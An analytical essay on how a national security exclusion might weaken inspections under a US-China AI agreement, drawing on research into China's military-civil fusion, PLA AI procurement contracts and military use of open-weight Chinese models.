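# China's military-civil fusion and national security exclusions in AI agreements

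## What a national security exclusion would do in an AI agreement

A national security exclusion is a clause in an international agreement that lets a state keep certain organisations, sites, activities or information out of the agreement's declarations and inspections. Diplomats often call it a carve-out. Several arms-control treaties contain one, and an AI agreement that relied on inspections probably would too, because the AI systems that write software and answer customers' questions are also useful to armies.

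Suppose the United States and China have signed such an agreement, and each has promised to report its large AI projects and let inspectors check the reports. Inspectors arrive at a data centre in western China owned by a company best known for its chatbot. The manager says they cannot come in because the building is used for defence work.

He may well be right. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China tries to join its civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and facilities. A company that sells a chatbot to the public may therefore also work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. But he may also be making an excuse. The inspectors cannot tell which from the gate, and what they can do next depends on how the agreement words its exclusion.

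If the agreement had no exclusion, the refusal would itself count against China. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, or presume that it hides one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. With an exclusion, the manager is exercising a right that his government negotiated, so inspectors can't infer a violation from his refusal or tell whether it is honest. American AI companies also work for the Pentagon, and one of their managers in Virginia could give Chinese inspectors the same answer.

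### Four things an exclusion can cover

To illustrate the choices with invented numbers, suppose the data centre holds 20,000 AI chips. Five hundred sort sonar recordings for the Chinese navy, and the other 19,500 train the next version of the chatbot. The company's five other data centres have no military customers.

An exclusion can apply to an entire organisation. If the clause exempts any company that supplies the armed forces, a company with six data centres and a single navy contract is exempt, and inspectors lose access to all six.

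The exclusion can instead apply to a site. China would list this one address, much as it might list a naval base. Inspectors would lose access to the 20,000 chips there but could still visit the other five buildings. But the company can move whatever it most wants to hide into the exempt building.

An exclusion for an activity would cover only the sonar work, wherever the company did it, so inspectors would lose access only to the 500 chips. As written, this clause is much narrower than the other two, but it is harder to apply. Somebody has to show the inspectors which chips do which job, and the same chip can switch from sorting sonar recordings to training a chatbot from one day to the next.

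Finally, an exclusion can cover information rather than hardware. Inspectors can go everywhere and count every chip, but they may not, for example, see the navy's recordings or learn what the navy wants to find in them. Whether inspectors can still do their job depends on whether they need the hidden information.

So the same small navy contract could exclude anywhere from none to all of the company's chips. Chips that an exclusion keeps out of declaration or inspection are *excluded compute*, and the amount of excluded compute is the best single measure of how much an exclusion weakens the agreement.

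How much an exclusion gives up depends on who decides when it applies, as well as on what it exempts. An exclusion is *self-judging* if the state that invokes it decides this alone. Under a self-judging exclusion for military activities, China could declare that all 20,000 chips were used for navy work, and the inspectors would have no standing to disagree. An exclusion for whole organisations might well give up less if it covered only a short list that both governments had agreed in advance.

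### What the inspectors would be checking

Under the kind of agreement at issue, states declare their large AI training runs and the chips they use for them, and inspectors check whether the declarations are true and complete.

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single elementary step, such as multiplying two numbers. *AI chips* are processors that do huge numbers of these steps at once, and they are commonly compared with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Training compute appeals to treaty designers because it leaves physical traces. The thousands of chips used to train a model fill a building and draw a great deal of electricity,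 while the resulting weights fit on a few hard drives. But the same chips can also run existing models (*inference*), so it is impossible to tell from the number of chips alone what they are being used for.

Two published proposals describe in some detail what inspection would involve. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, ask how states could verify almost any rule on large-scale AI, without arguing for a particular set of rules. They define large-scale AI as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would check that each declared model came from the data and code that the developer reported and has the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a test of whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. They would also check that nothing had gone undeclared, in known data centres or hidden ones.

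An exclusion would most weaken that search for undeclared work. One method that Baker and colleagues describe uses sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre has done, then checks whether the declared jobs add up to that total. If inspectors may not ask what 20,000 excluded chips did last year, they cannot rule out that the chips trained a forbidden model. An excluded data centre is still better than a secret one, since satellite images and its power supply give outsiders some idea of its size, though not of what it was used for.

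The other proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes much further. It aims to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, which Scher and colleagues think could cause human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of that danger. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would check where the AI chips are and what each cluster is doing, and at first they would need continuing physical access to the hardware.

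This plan leaves very little room for excluded compute. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, hardware that cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Even the 500 navy chips would be about thirty times that limit. At least under rules this strict, an exclusion large enough to be useful to a modern military would therefore be large enough to worry the other side. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of chips and could more easily tolerate a small military remainder.

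Despite this harm, either government might want an exclusion because inspectors can carry secrets home. Scher and colleagues list the possible leak of sensitive information as a drawback of their verification plan. Baker and colleagues hope to prevent such leaks with security features in the chips, or with attached devices that both sides have vetted, which would confirm that a declaration is true without showing anyone the model or the data. If these worked, a state could let them into a military data centre and keep its secrets, and the case for a broad exclusion would be much weaker. But many of them did not exist when Baker and colleagues wrote, and they expected that a determined state could get around the hardware methods until engineers had made substantial progress. Until then, verification has to rely on interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary spying. The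 first two will not reassure a government that is nervous about its military secrets, so it has a reason to ask for a wide exclusion now, even if it might accept a narrower one in ten years.

A broad national security exclusion would make some agreements unworkable. Baker and colleagues think states might want to verify limits on military AI itself, among other rules. If a treaty restricted military AI but exempted everything military from inspection, each state could only trust the others to comply.

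### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

No inspection agreement on AI exists. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed there to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from the state broadcaster's news service, CCTV News (央视新闻), named the two leads as Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Both are economic officials, and neither commands the forces whose data centres an exclusion would protect.

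Xi was in Washington on a state visit that same week. The visit produced an agreement between the two governments to establish an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which match almost word for word. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing wrote "in" November.

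The results were modest, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. An incident channel could still be valuable because it lets one government quickly warn the other when something goes wrong, but it gives neither the right to inspect the other's data centres. Trump was reluctant at the time to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

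In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange might help later inspectors, who would need tests that both countries accept, but it would not let either country's officials test the other's models.

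Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

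It is not clear how much this covers. Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and another time to a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

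The AI dialogue may have held its own session in November, separate from the presidents' meeting, but this is unconfirmed, and the two governments have announced no result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Nothing the two governments have announced provides for verification. The dialogue is for exchanging views, the channel is for warnings, and the November understanding is a statement of intent that each side will have to take on faith. That understanding also concerns the systems that any exclusion would shield from inspection first. To find out whether a human approves a Chinese or American strike, inspectors would have to examine military command software, and neither government seems likely to agree to that. An agreement on training runs and chips would require less of both governments, because companies own most of the hardware and most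 of its use is civilian.

How much a national security exclusion would narrow an agreement depends on how many AI companies could claim to be doing defence work. If only a few specialised contractors in each country qualify, inspectors could still monitor nearly everyone who trains a powerful model. If a single PLA contract, a university partnership or a government investor is enough to qualify, the exclusion might cover almost every Chinese developer, and an equivalent American exclusion might cover most of the leading US companies.

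It is also unclear whether two rivals could accept an exclusion that both may use. Each would gain some privacy for its own military work but would have to allow the other the same. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Given that concern, the US will want to know a good deal about any chips that China proposes to place under the exclusion.

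## How military-civil fusion draws companies and universities into defence work

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian economy with the defence industry since the late 1970s, at first mainly to help the civilian side. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced *civil-military integration*, which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study of who sells AI to the PLA. The newer term, military-civil fusion, first gained authority in 2007, when Hu Jintao used it in his report to the Party Congress, according to CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*.

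Xi Jinping has put more weight on the opposite flow, from civilian companies to the armed forces, which analysts call "spin-on". In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai trace his interest to the weakness of a defence sector dominated by slow state-owned conglomerates. Private companies were producing most of the new technology, and the PLA had little access to them.

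In 2015 the Party's Central Committee made fusion a national strategy, and in 2017 Xi set up a central commission to oversee it. At its first meeting that June, he told the commission to build up an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", according to the Pentagon text excerpted in *US Report on China*. In *China's Military–Civil Fusion Innovation Ecosystem and Implications for India*, Singh (2026) explains the phrase as a single national framework that lets Beijing direct civilian and military resources towards the same goals. China's 2017 national AI plan applied fusion to AI and listed command decisions, war games and weapons among the military uses.

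The term "military-civil fusion" has largely disappeared from China's public documents. The premier's annual report to the legislature had included it since 2014, but Li Keqiang left it out in 2020, as Ho noted in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* The 2016 five-year plan mentioned fusion at least ten times and the next plan did not mention it at all, according to The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024). Liza Tobin, who was China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, thinks American criticism caused the change. "We made it radioactive," she told The Wire China. McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear but find that the policy's goals have not changed.

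China's *15th Five-Year Plan*, which the government released in March 2026, supports ties between the armed forces and civilian organisations. Chapter 56 never uses the word "fusion", at least in English translation, and its title refers instead to "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". But the government promises there to coordinate military and civilian planning, share resources between the two and make it easier for the armed forces to adopt civilian technology. *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, published by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, treats the new phrase as fusion's successor. To define a useful exclusion and its limits, negotiators would therefore have to describe the ties themselves rather than rely on the policy's name.

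### What the state offers and what it gets

The simplest way for a company to enter defence work is to sell to the military. Since 2015 the authorities have been creating public platforms where private firms can bid for military contracts. A firm can fulfil one contract and never work for the PLA again, but if it performs well it can gain access to invitation-only contracts, which may pay better than civilian sales. Most contracts are small. In the data that McFaul and colleagues collected for 2023 and 2024, the average AI contract for a company that did not report state ownership was worth about $170,000, a trivial amount for a developer that trains large models.

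Firms that want regular military business can register as suppliers, which brings subsidies and some prestige. Those that develop or make advanced weapons systems also need a licence, the Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate. Only about 1,000 private companies held one in 2016, according to Kania and Laskai, though many military suppliers do not need it. Registration shows that a company wants military customers, and the certificate shows that the government will let it work on weapons, but a company can have both without a current contract.

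To do secret work, a contractor also needs a *secrecy qualification*, which certifies that it can protect military secrets. Kania and Laskai found that the licensing and confidentiality rules were a serious obstacle even for willing firms. As of 2021, a company with foreign investors could not obtain the necessary licences, and investors from Hong Kong or Macau counted as foreign. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock-market listing and relisted in China, apparently to demonstrate its loyalty. Officials might make exceptions for especially valuable companies, but Kania and Laskai expected the requirements to keep many of China's leading technology companies from participating fully in fusion. If that is still true, an exclusion limited to secret contractors might leave some of the largest AI developers open to inspection.

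Universities go through similar procedures. Tsinghua University in Beijing is best known abroad for its civilian science, but it also does classified military research. Under archive rules it revised in June 2025, its staff must keep the original contracts for defence research, the approvals for defence laboratories, and the papers from the first and later reviews of its defence qualifications (Tsinghua University, 2025). These qualifications need renewing, so Tsinghua must keep satisfying the authorities for as long as it wants the work. Companion rules cover projects that the military assigns to the university and name the office that manages them.

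The state also invests through *guidance funds*, which combine public and private money and put it into industries that the government wants to promote. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 such funds for fusion since 2015, with a combined target of about $68.5 billion, but warned that some did not spend all they raised and might have claimed more than they had. The largest shareholders of the national fund, set up in 2018, are the finance ministry and two state-owned defence conglomerates, CETC (electronics) and AVIC (aircraft). The fund has invested in more than 150 companies, according to The Wire China, which also found that at least 18 listed companies had disguised the fund's name in shareholder reports by deleting the characters for "military-civil fusion" or replacing them with asterisks. These companies were presumably worried about American sanctions. An investment from the fund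 gives the state, and indirectly the two conglomerates, a stake in a company, but the company may have no military customers.

Joint laboratories create a closer tie because civilian and military researchers work on the same problem. In 2016 China's defence-industry regulator called for more national defence laboratories and innovation centres to bring these researchers together. Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, ran a laboratory with CETC that reportedly worked on AI for military command. Universities are much more involved than companies. According to Kania and Laskai, several hundred universities take military money, teach military students, do defence research or have set up laboratories for it, whereas most companies had no known deep involvement. The civilian partner gets funding and equipment, and the PLA gets help from people it could not easily hire. Even so, a university's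 tie may be limited to one laboratory on a large campus.

The government has also named several companies to a "national team" in AI. Baidu took on self-driving cars, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech technology. Each runs an open platform that other developers can use, including military engineers, who can also use open American software. Membership brings prestige and influence over a field that the state favours, but Kania and Laskai found it unclear what else a company owes in return. A company's place on the team is therefore weak evidence that it does military work.

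Party committees inside companies let the Chinese Communist Party press its priorities on managers, and the state can make cheap finance conditional on serving those priorities. In the *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to improve "Party-building" in private companies. The committees tie companies to the Party, which commands the PLA, but they do not turn companies into defence contractors or guarantee obedience. Research that Kania and Laskai cite found that even state-owned companies often complied with Party orders only symbolically, and that the political connections of a private company's board or chief executive mattered most.

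The last channel is defence mobilisation, which means preparing to put civilian resources to military use in a war or emergency. In the same plan, the government says it will build up mobilisation capacity and reserve forces, ensure that all major infrastructure meets defence requirements, and have military and civilian bodies share "important facilities" and general-purpose equipment. The chapter does not define "important facilities", which might well include large data centres. Mobilisation could therefore involve companies that have never sold anything to the PLA.

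### What a company can refuse

Most of these channels are voluntary, so a company can choose not to bid, register, apply for a secrecy qualification, accept a fund's money or open a joint laboratory. Some have good commercial reasons not to. Companies with customers abroad risk sanctions and bad publicity, and until recently many high-tech firms found that civilian markets paid better.

Standing legal duties apply whether or not a company seeks military business. The 1997 National Defence Law threatened to punish anyone who refused to perform defence obligations, and the 2015 National Security Law made safeguarding national security a duty of every enterprise and citizen. These duties are so broad and vague that officials could stretch them to cover a demand for technology, but Kania and Laskai found no law that explicitly required companies to take part in fusion. China's legislature put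 a dedicated fusion law on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by autumn 2018, but the draft then made little progress. Beijing would have had less reason to want such a law if it already had all the authority it needed.

### How far the policy binds

American officials have often described fusion as compulsory. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Mike Pence, then vice-president, said this applied to foreign companies in China too. Tobin makes a similar argument without relying on any particular statute. She told The Wire China that American companies can opt out of military work, whereas in China "the party is above the law" and others sometimes use foreign companies' inventions without the companies' informed consent.

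Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, helps explain why this view has been so influential in Washington. He argues that outsiders find it harder to tell civilian from military technology when a country's private businesses answer more to the state and its civilian and defence industries are more closely intertwined. As American officials came to see more of both in China, they lost confidence that they could separate safe buyers from unsafe ones, and in 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country. Officials could reason this way without believing that every Chinese company works for the PLA, because they couldn't tell which ones don't.

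Kania and Laskai think Pompeo and Pence were wrong about the law and also overestimated how much fusion had taken place. Chinese experts estimated that only 2 per cent of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Companies also resisted officials' demands for data. The ride-hailing company Didi stalled when the internet regulator asked for user data, then handed over paper printouts, which are much harder to search. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. Both agencies were civilian, and the PLA would probably be harder to stall.

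They accept that the Party can force a company to hand over a technology if it wants that technology badly enough. They doubt that it does so routinely, or that it could run a defence industry this way. Most military systems have tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and coercion is a poor way to get that many companies to collaborate.

This argument is strong for fighter aircraft but weaker for AI, because a trained model is easy to copy. A single order could get the PLA most of what it wanted from a developer. The PLA would still need engineers to adapt the model and keep it running, and they might cooperate no more than Didi did. Even so, the fact that officials rarely use their power to compel is less reassuring for AI than for most military technology.

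The evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours Kania and Laskai's view that the state does not simply compel companies to do defence work, but gives less support to their view that companies are reluctant to do it. In the AI contract data that McFaul and colleagues studied, nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts did not report state ownership, and more than twice as many organisations bid as won. Companies would have little need to compete if the state were simply ordering them to serve. These figures cannot show that the old 2 per cent estimate has risen, since they describe the PLA's suppliers and not the whole private sector. McFaul and colleagues also could not tell whether fusion policy had attracted the bidders, and their data come from public notices, which would not reveal a forced transfer.

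Tang reports in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that the defence supply chain still often shuts out civilian firms. He takes the plan's promise of better "green channels", which are fast routes for civilian technology into the armed forces, as a sign that the ordinary routes still don't work well. The Pentagon's assessment is now more measured than Pompeo's. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says the PLA can probably use fusion to outsource more research to private companies, but that inefficient state-owned enterprises still dominate the defence sector.

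The policy is still important. Kania herself told a US congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023) that fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States, above all in new technologies. Most companies that work for the PLA seem to do so because it pays, but the state can still demand more from them, and from everyone else, in an emergency.

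### Available, a past supplier, or doing secret work now

People arguing about military-civil fusion often conflate three degrees of connection to the military, and an exclusion in an AI agreement would have to choose between them.

Almost every capable Chinese company is *available* to the PLA, in the sense that the state could call on it under the general security laws, through mobilisation or by political pressure. Pompeo and Tobin are mainly describing this kind of availability. If it were enough to exempt a company from inspection, China could exempt its whole AI industry.

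A smaller group *has sold* something to the PLA, which a contract or public award notice can often confirm. But if the sale was a single translation tool three years ago, inspecting the company's data centre today would not threaten any military secret. An exclusion for past suppliers would also tempt developers to avoid inspections by selling the PLA something cheap.

The narrowest group consists of organisations *doing secret work now*, under a contract that involves classified information. A state has a good reason to keep inspectors away from them, or at least from the people and machines doing the work. A secrecy qualification would help to identify these contractors, but it shows only that an organisation is allowed to handle secrets. A university like Tsinghua can hold defence qualifications while most of its laboratories do ordinary civilian science. Inspectors would also need evidence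 that a secret project was under way and where it was taking place.

Even this test would leave Beijing some discretion. Under rules that China's state secrecy bureau issued in 2025, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, decides which kinds of military information are secret. Officials are supposed to classify precisely and as little as possible under the same rules. But a government could close a data centre to inspectors by giving it a small classified project, so the agreement would also have to limit how much of the building one project could close.

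## Which AI suppliers and developers work with the Chinese military

The best public evidence of who has sold AI to the PLA is the PLA's own procurement notices. McFaul and colleagues at CSET, a Georgetown research centre, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards published between January 2023 and December 2024. They believe that no published study has used a larger set. An earlier CSET study covered nearly 350 contracts from 2020.

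The researchers started with a much larger body of military procurement documents and kept those containing Chinese terms connected with AI, such as "machine learning" or "unmanned". They then classified each notice by matching the project's title against longer lists of keywords and by using a small OpenAI language model to judge whether the purchase met their definition of AI. They accepted the result if the two methods agreed, and otherwise a person read the notice and decided. They also used the model to extract the winner, the bidders and the prices, and checked part of its work by hand.

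The definition excludes medical purchases but otherwise covers anything that may involve developing or using AI, including hardware that might run it and the collection or labelling of data. Drones, robots, virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems all count. A company can therefore appear in the data as an AI supplier because it sold the army a few drones, even if it has never trained a large model.

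### From 3,789 bidders to 25 main suppliers

How many organisations look "military" depends on how much business it takes to qualify.

| Test | Organisations | Share of winners | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared as a bidder at least once | 3,789 | – | – |
| Won at least one contract | 1,560 | 100% | 100% |
| Won at least two | 338 | 22% | about 57% |
| Won at least three | 174 | 11% | 45% |
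| The 25 biggest winners | 25 | under 2% | 23% |

Of the 1,560 organisations that won contracts, 1,222 won exactly one and 338 won at least two. The repeat winners therefore account for about 1,635 of the 2,857 contracts, or 57 per cent. Requiring a second contract excludes nearly four in five winners, and requiring a third excludes about half of the rest.

The count of 3,789 bidders is too low, because each notice names at most three of the organisations that competed. The count of winners depends on whether subsidiaries are counted separately from their parents. McFaul and colleagues first found 1,747 winners, of which 439 had won at least twice. They then credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent wherever the subsidiary acknowledged having one, which reduced the 439 to 338 and apparently the 1,747 to 1,560. They do not seem to have merged the bidders in the same way, since 3,789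 is close to the sum of the 1,747 original winners and the "nearly 2,000" organisations that bid without winning. The share of recorded bidders that won a contract is therefore probably closer to 46 per cent than to the 41 per cent that the published figures imply.

The list of suppliers groups subsidiaries under their parent organisations, so an inspector would see more separate organisations than it shows. The electronics conglomerate CETC counts once, although it has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, also counts once, although 44 of its affiliates appeared as bidders.

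A company with a single public award may do more work for the PLA than that award suggests, because these notices would not show any invitation-only or classified work it has won since.

### Who the repeat suppliers are

McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations with at least two awards. They call 243 of them *nontraditional vendors*, meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Another 55 are universities and research institutes, and the remaining 40 are state-owned enterprises.

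Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned enterprises won more money. Where the notices gave a price, state-owned enterprises took $242.9 million and nontraditional vendors $100.8 million. State-owned enterprises' contracts averaged about $747,000, more than four times the average for nontraditional vendors. CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any company. Of the fifteen organisations with the most awards, eleven were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

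Most of the nontraditional vendors are young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, and 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest. Registered capital is an imperfect measure of size, but companies that train frontier models usually need far more capital than this. Many vendors sell specialised products. PIESAT, which is listed in Shanghai, sells software for analysing satellite images and simulating combat. Chengdu JOUAV makes drones, and most of its 12 contracts were for drones and related equipment.

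A few nontraditional vendors do much more sensitive work. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former fighter aircraft designer, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001. The force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. Two provincial-level governments had invested heavily in Tengden, but the study still counts it as a nontraditional vendor because it classifies companies by what they report about their owners.

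The ownership of iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor, is even harder to interpret. The company won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system and another for decision-support software. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, the speech-technology company on China's "national team" in AI. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners' ultimate beneficiaries. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other state bodies. McFaul and colleagues count iFlytek Digital separately because it does not report being part of a state-owned enterprise or research institution.

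A list of military suppliers could reasonably include only iFlytek Digital or both it and iFlytek. Listing only iFlytek Digital follows legal ownership, while listing both assumes that the sale changed little about who runs the business. If an agreement exempted military suppliers by name, this choice could decide whether inspectors may visit iFlytek, a large AI developer. iFlytek could also affect the answer by selling or reacquiring a subsidiary.

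### Universities with military contracts

The Seven Sons of National Defence are universities overseen by China's industry ministry, with long, close ties to the defence industry. All seven won AI-related contracts, 114 between them. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won 33, including one worth almost $700,000 for designing and testing an algorithm, with no purpose listed in the notice. Harbin Engineering University had a contract to develop a model for swarms of underwater drones. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won another 92 contracts.

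The remaining research institutions, most of them civilian universities, won more than 200 contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua won seven. One of Tsinghua's contracts was for software that generates virtual targets for drones. McFaul and colleagues think this software might help the PLA test how drones aim.

Other winners had no prominent military links. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that working with them would help the PLA. Of the 51 universities with at least two AI awards, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had not assessed the other eight. East China Normal University, which it rated as low risk, won five contracts, including one for unmanned vehicle navigation software. Beijing University of Technology, which it had not assessed, won three, including one for a prototype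 that lets groups of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

These contracts were for applied work with clear military uses, so a university's civilian reputation is weak evidence that it does no work for the PLA.

### What the contract data leave out

The notices do not include classified contracts, which a government would most want to protect from inspectors. McFaul and colleagues say their figures almost certainly underestimate what the PLA buys, and do not claim that the public notices are representative of its other purchases. The data for the first four months of 2023 are also incomplete, and about a quarter of notices give no price.

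Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts for which they were recorded as bidding, almost the same proportion as research institutions and state-owned enterprises. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state-owned enterprises face more competition than people often assume. This is plausible, but the data omit every bidder outside the top three, so the true success rates are lower for every group and might differ more between them.

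The data contain little information about the companies that train China's most powerful models, which is their most important gap for an AI agreement. McFaul and colleagues do not name Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot as winners. Some of these companies may still be among the 1,560 winners, most of which are unnamed. But only five of the repeat winners are headquartered in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, and the typical winner is a much smaller company with a narrower product.

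The number of winners, 1,560, is therefore a poor estimate of how many frontier developers work for the PLA. Most of the winners are not frontier developers, and a frontier developer might do secret work without appearing among them.

### What the PLA has asked for

The PLA invites bids by publishing requests for proposals, which describe in more detail what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) draws on more than 9,000 unclassified requests from 2023 and 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul translated the requests with a language model and then read a large number of them, focusing on intelligence, targeting, communications and command.

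PLA units wanted software that could recognise submarines in sonar data, and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. They also requested a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, and more ordinary equipment, such as cameras to guard military bases.

Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think that many were experiments and that the PLA published such specific requests to attract companies from outside the traditional defence industry. They could not tell whether anyone delivered a working product. Individual requests are also hard to check because the originals are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues chose not to cite them.

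*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes Chinese military requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and a DeepSeek model to use in propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province wanted a *cyber range*, a closed network on which soldiers practise hacking, that could use DeepSeek and similar models to automate attacks.

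### How the PLA can use a model without its developer

DeepSeek, like several other leading Chinese developers, releases *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The PLA can put such a model on a military network with no internet connection without paying the developer, which may never find out. A PLA request for a DeepSeek model therefore does not mean that DeepSeek works for the PLA.

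Foreign companies use the same models in the same way. Airbnb told American congressional investigators that it ran a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). It had not paid or signed an agreement with any Chinese developer.

The PLA usually hires companies other than DeepSeek to build systems around DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of PLA documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools based on these models. Private companies had won most of the resulting contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company eligible for classified work, which had 266 employees according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026).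 In February 2026, the PLA's procurement platform announced that the company was barred from military contracts for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid.

The Chinese military's use of American models is an even clearer example of military use without the developer's cooperation. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This is weak evidence that either company is a PLA contractor. A PLA request that names DeepSeek or Qwen is equally weak evidence of a contract, although the PLA could more easily get help from a Chinese developer if it wanted any.

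There is some doubt about how much the PLA will rely on these models. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too big for small drones, and that the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes proposed overly aggressive target choices. Other Chinese analysts worried that an adversary could study or manipulate an open model. As of October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation considered adoption to be at an early stage but expected it to grow.

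Using open-weight models helps the PLA, and American officials have good reason to care about it. But this use does not by itself create military secrets at the developer's data centre, so it gives China little reason to keep inspectors out. This would change if developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models. The PLA would then have to deal with the developers directly, and might want its own copy or a secure service.

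### What is known about seven developers

In the examples these studies describe, PLA units have asked for DeepSeek's models more often than any other developer's, but none of the studies identifies a contract with DeepSeek itself. The main American allegation concerns the company's ties to Chinese government interests, which the House Select Committee on China called "significant" in April 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025). The committee linked DeepSeek and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to hardware distributors with state connections and to Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. Such ties might make it easier for the PLA to approach DeepSeek, but they do not show that the PLA has done so.

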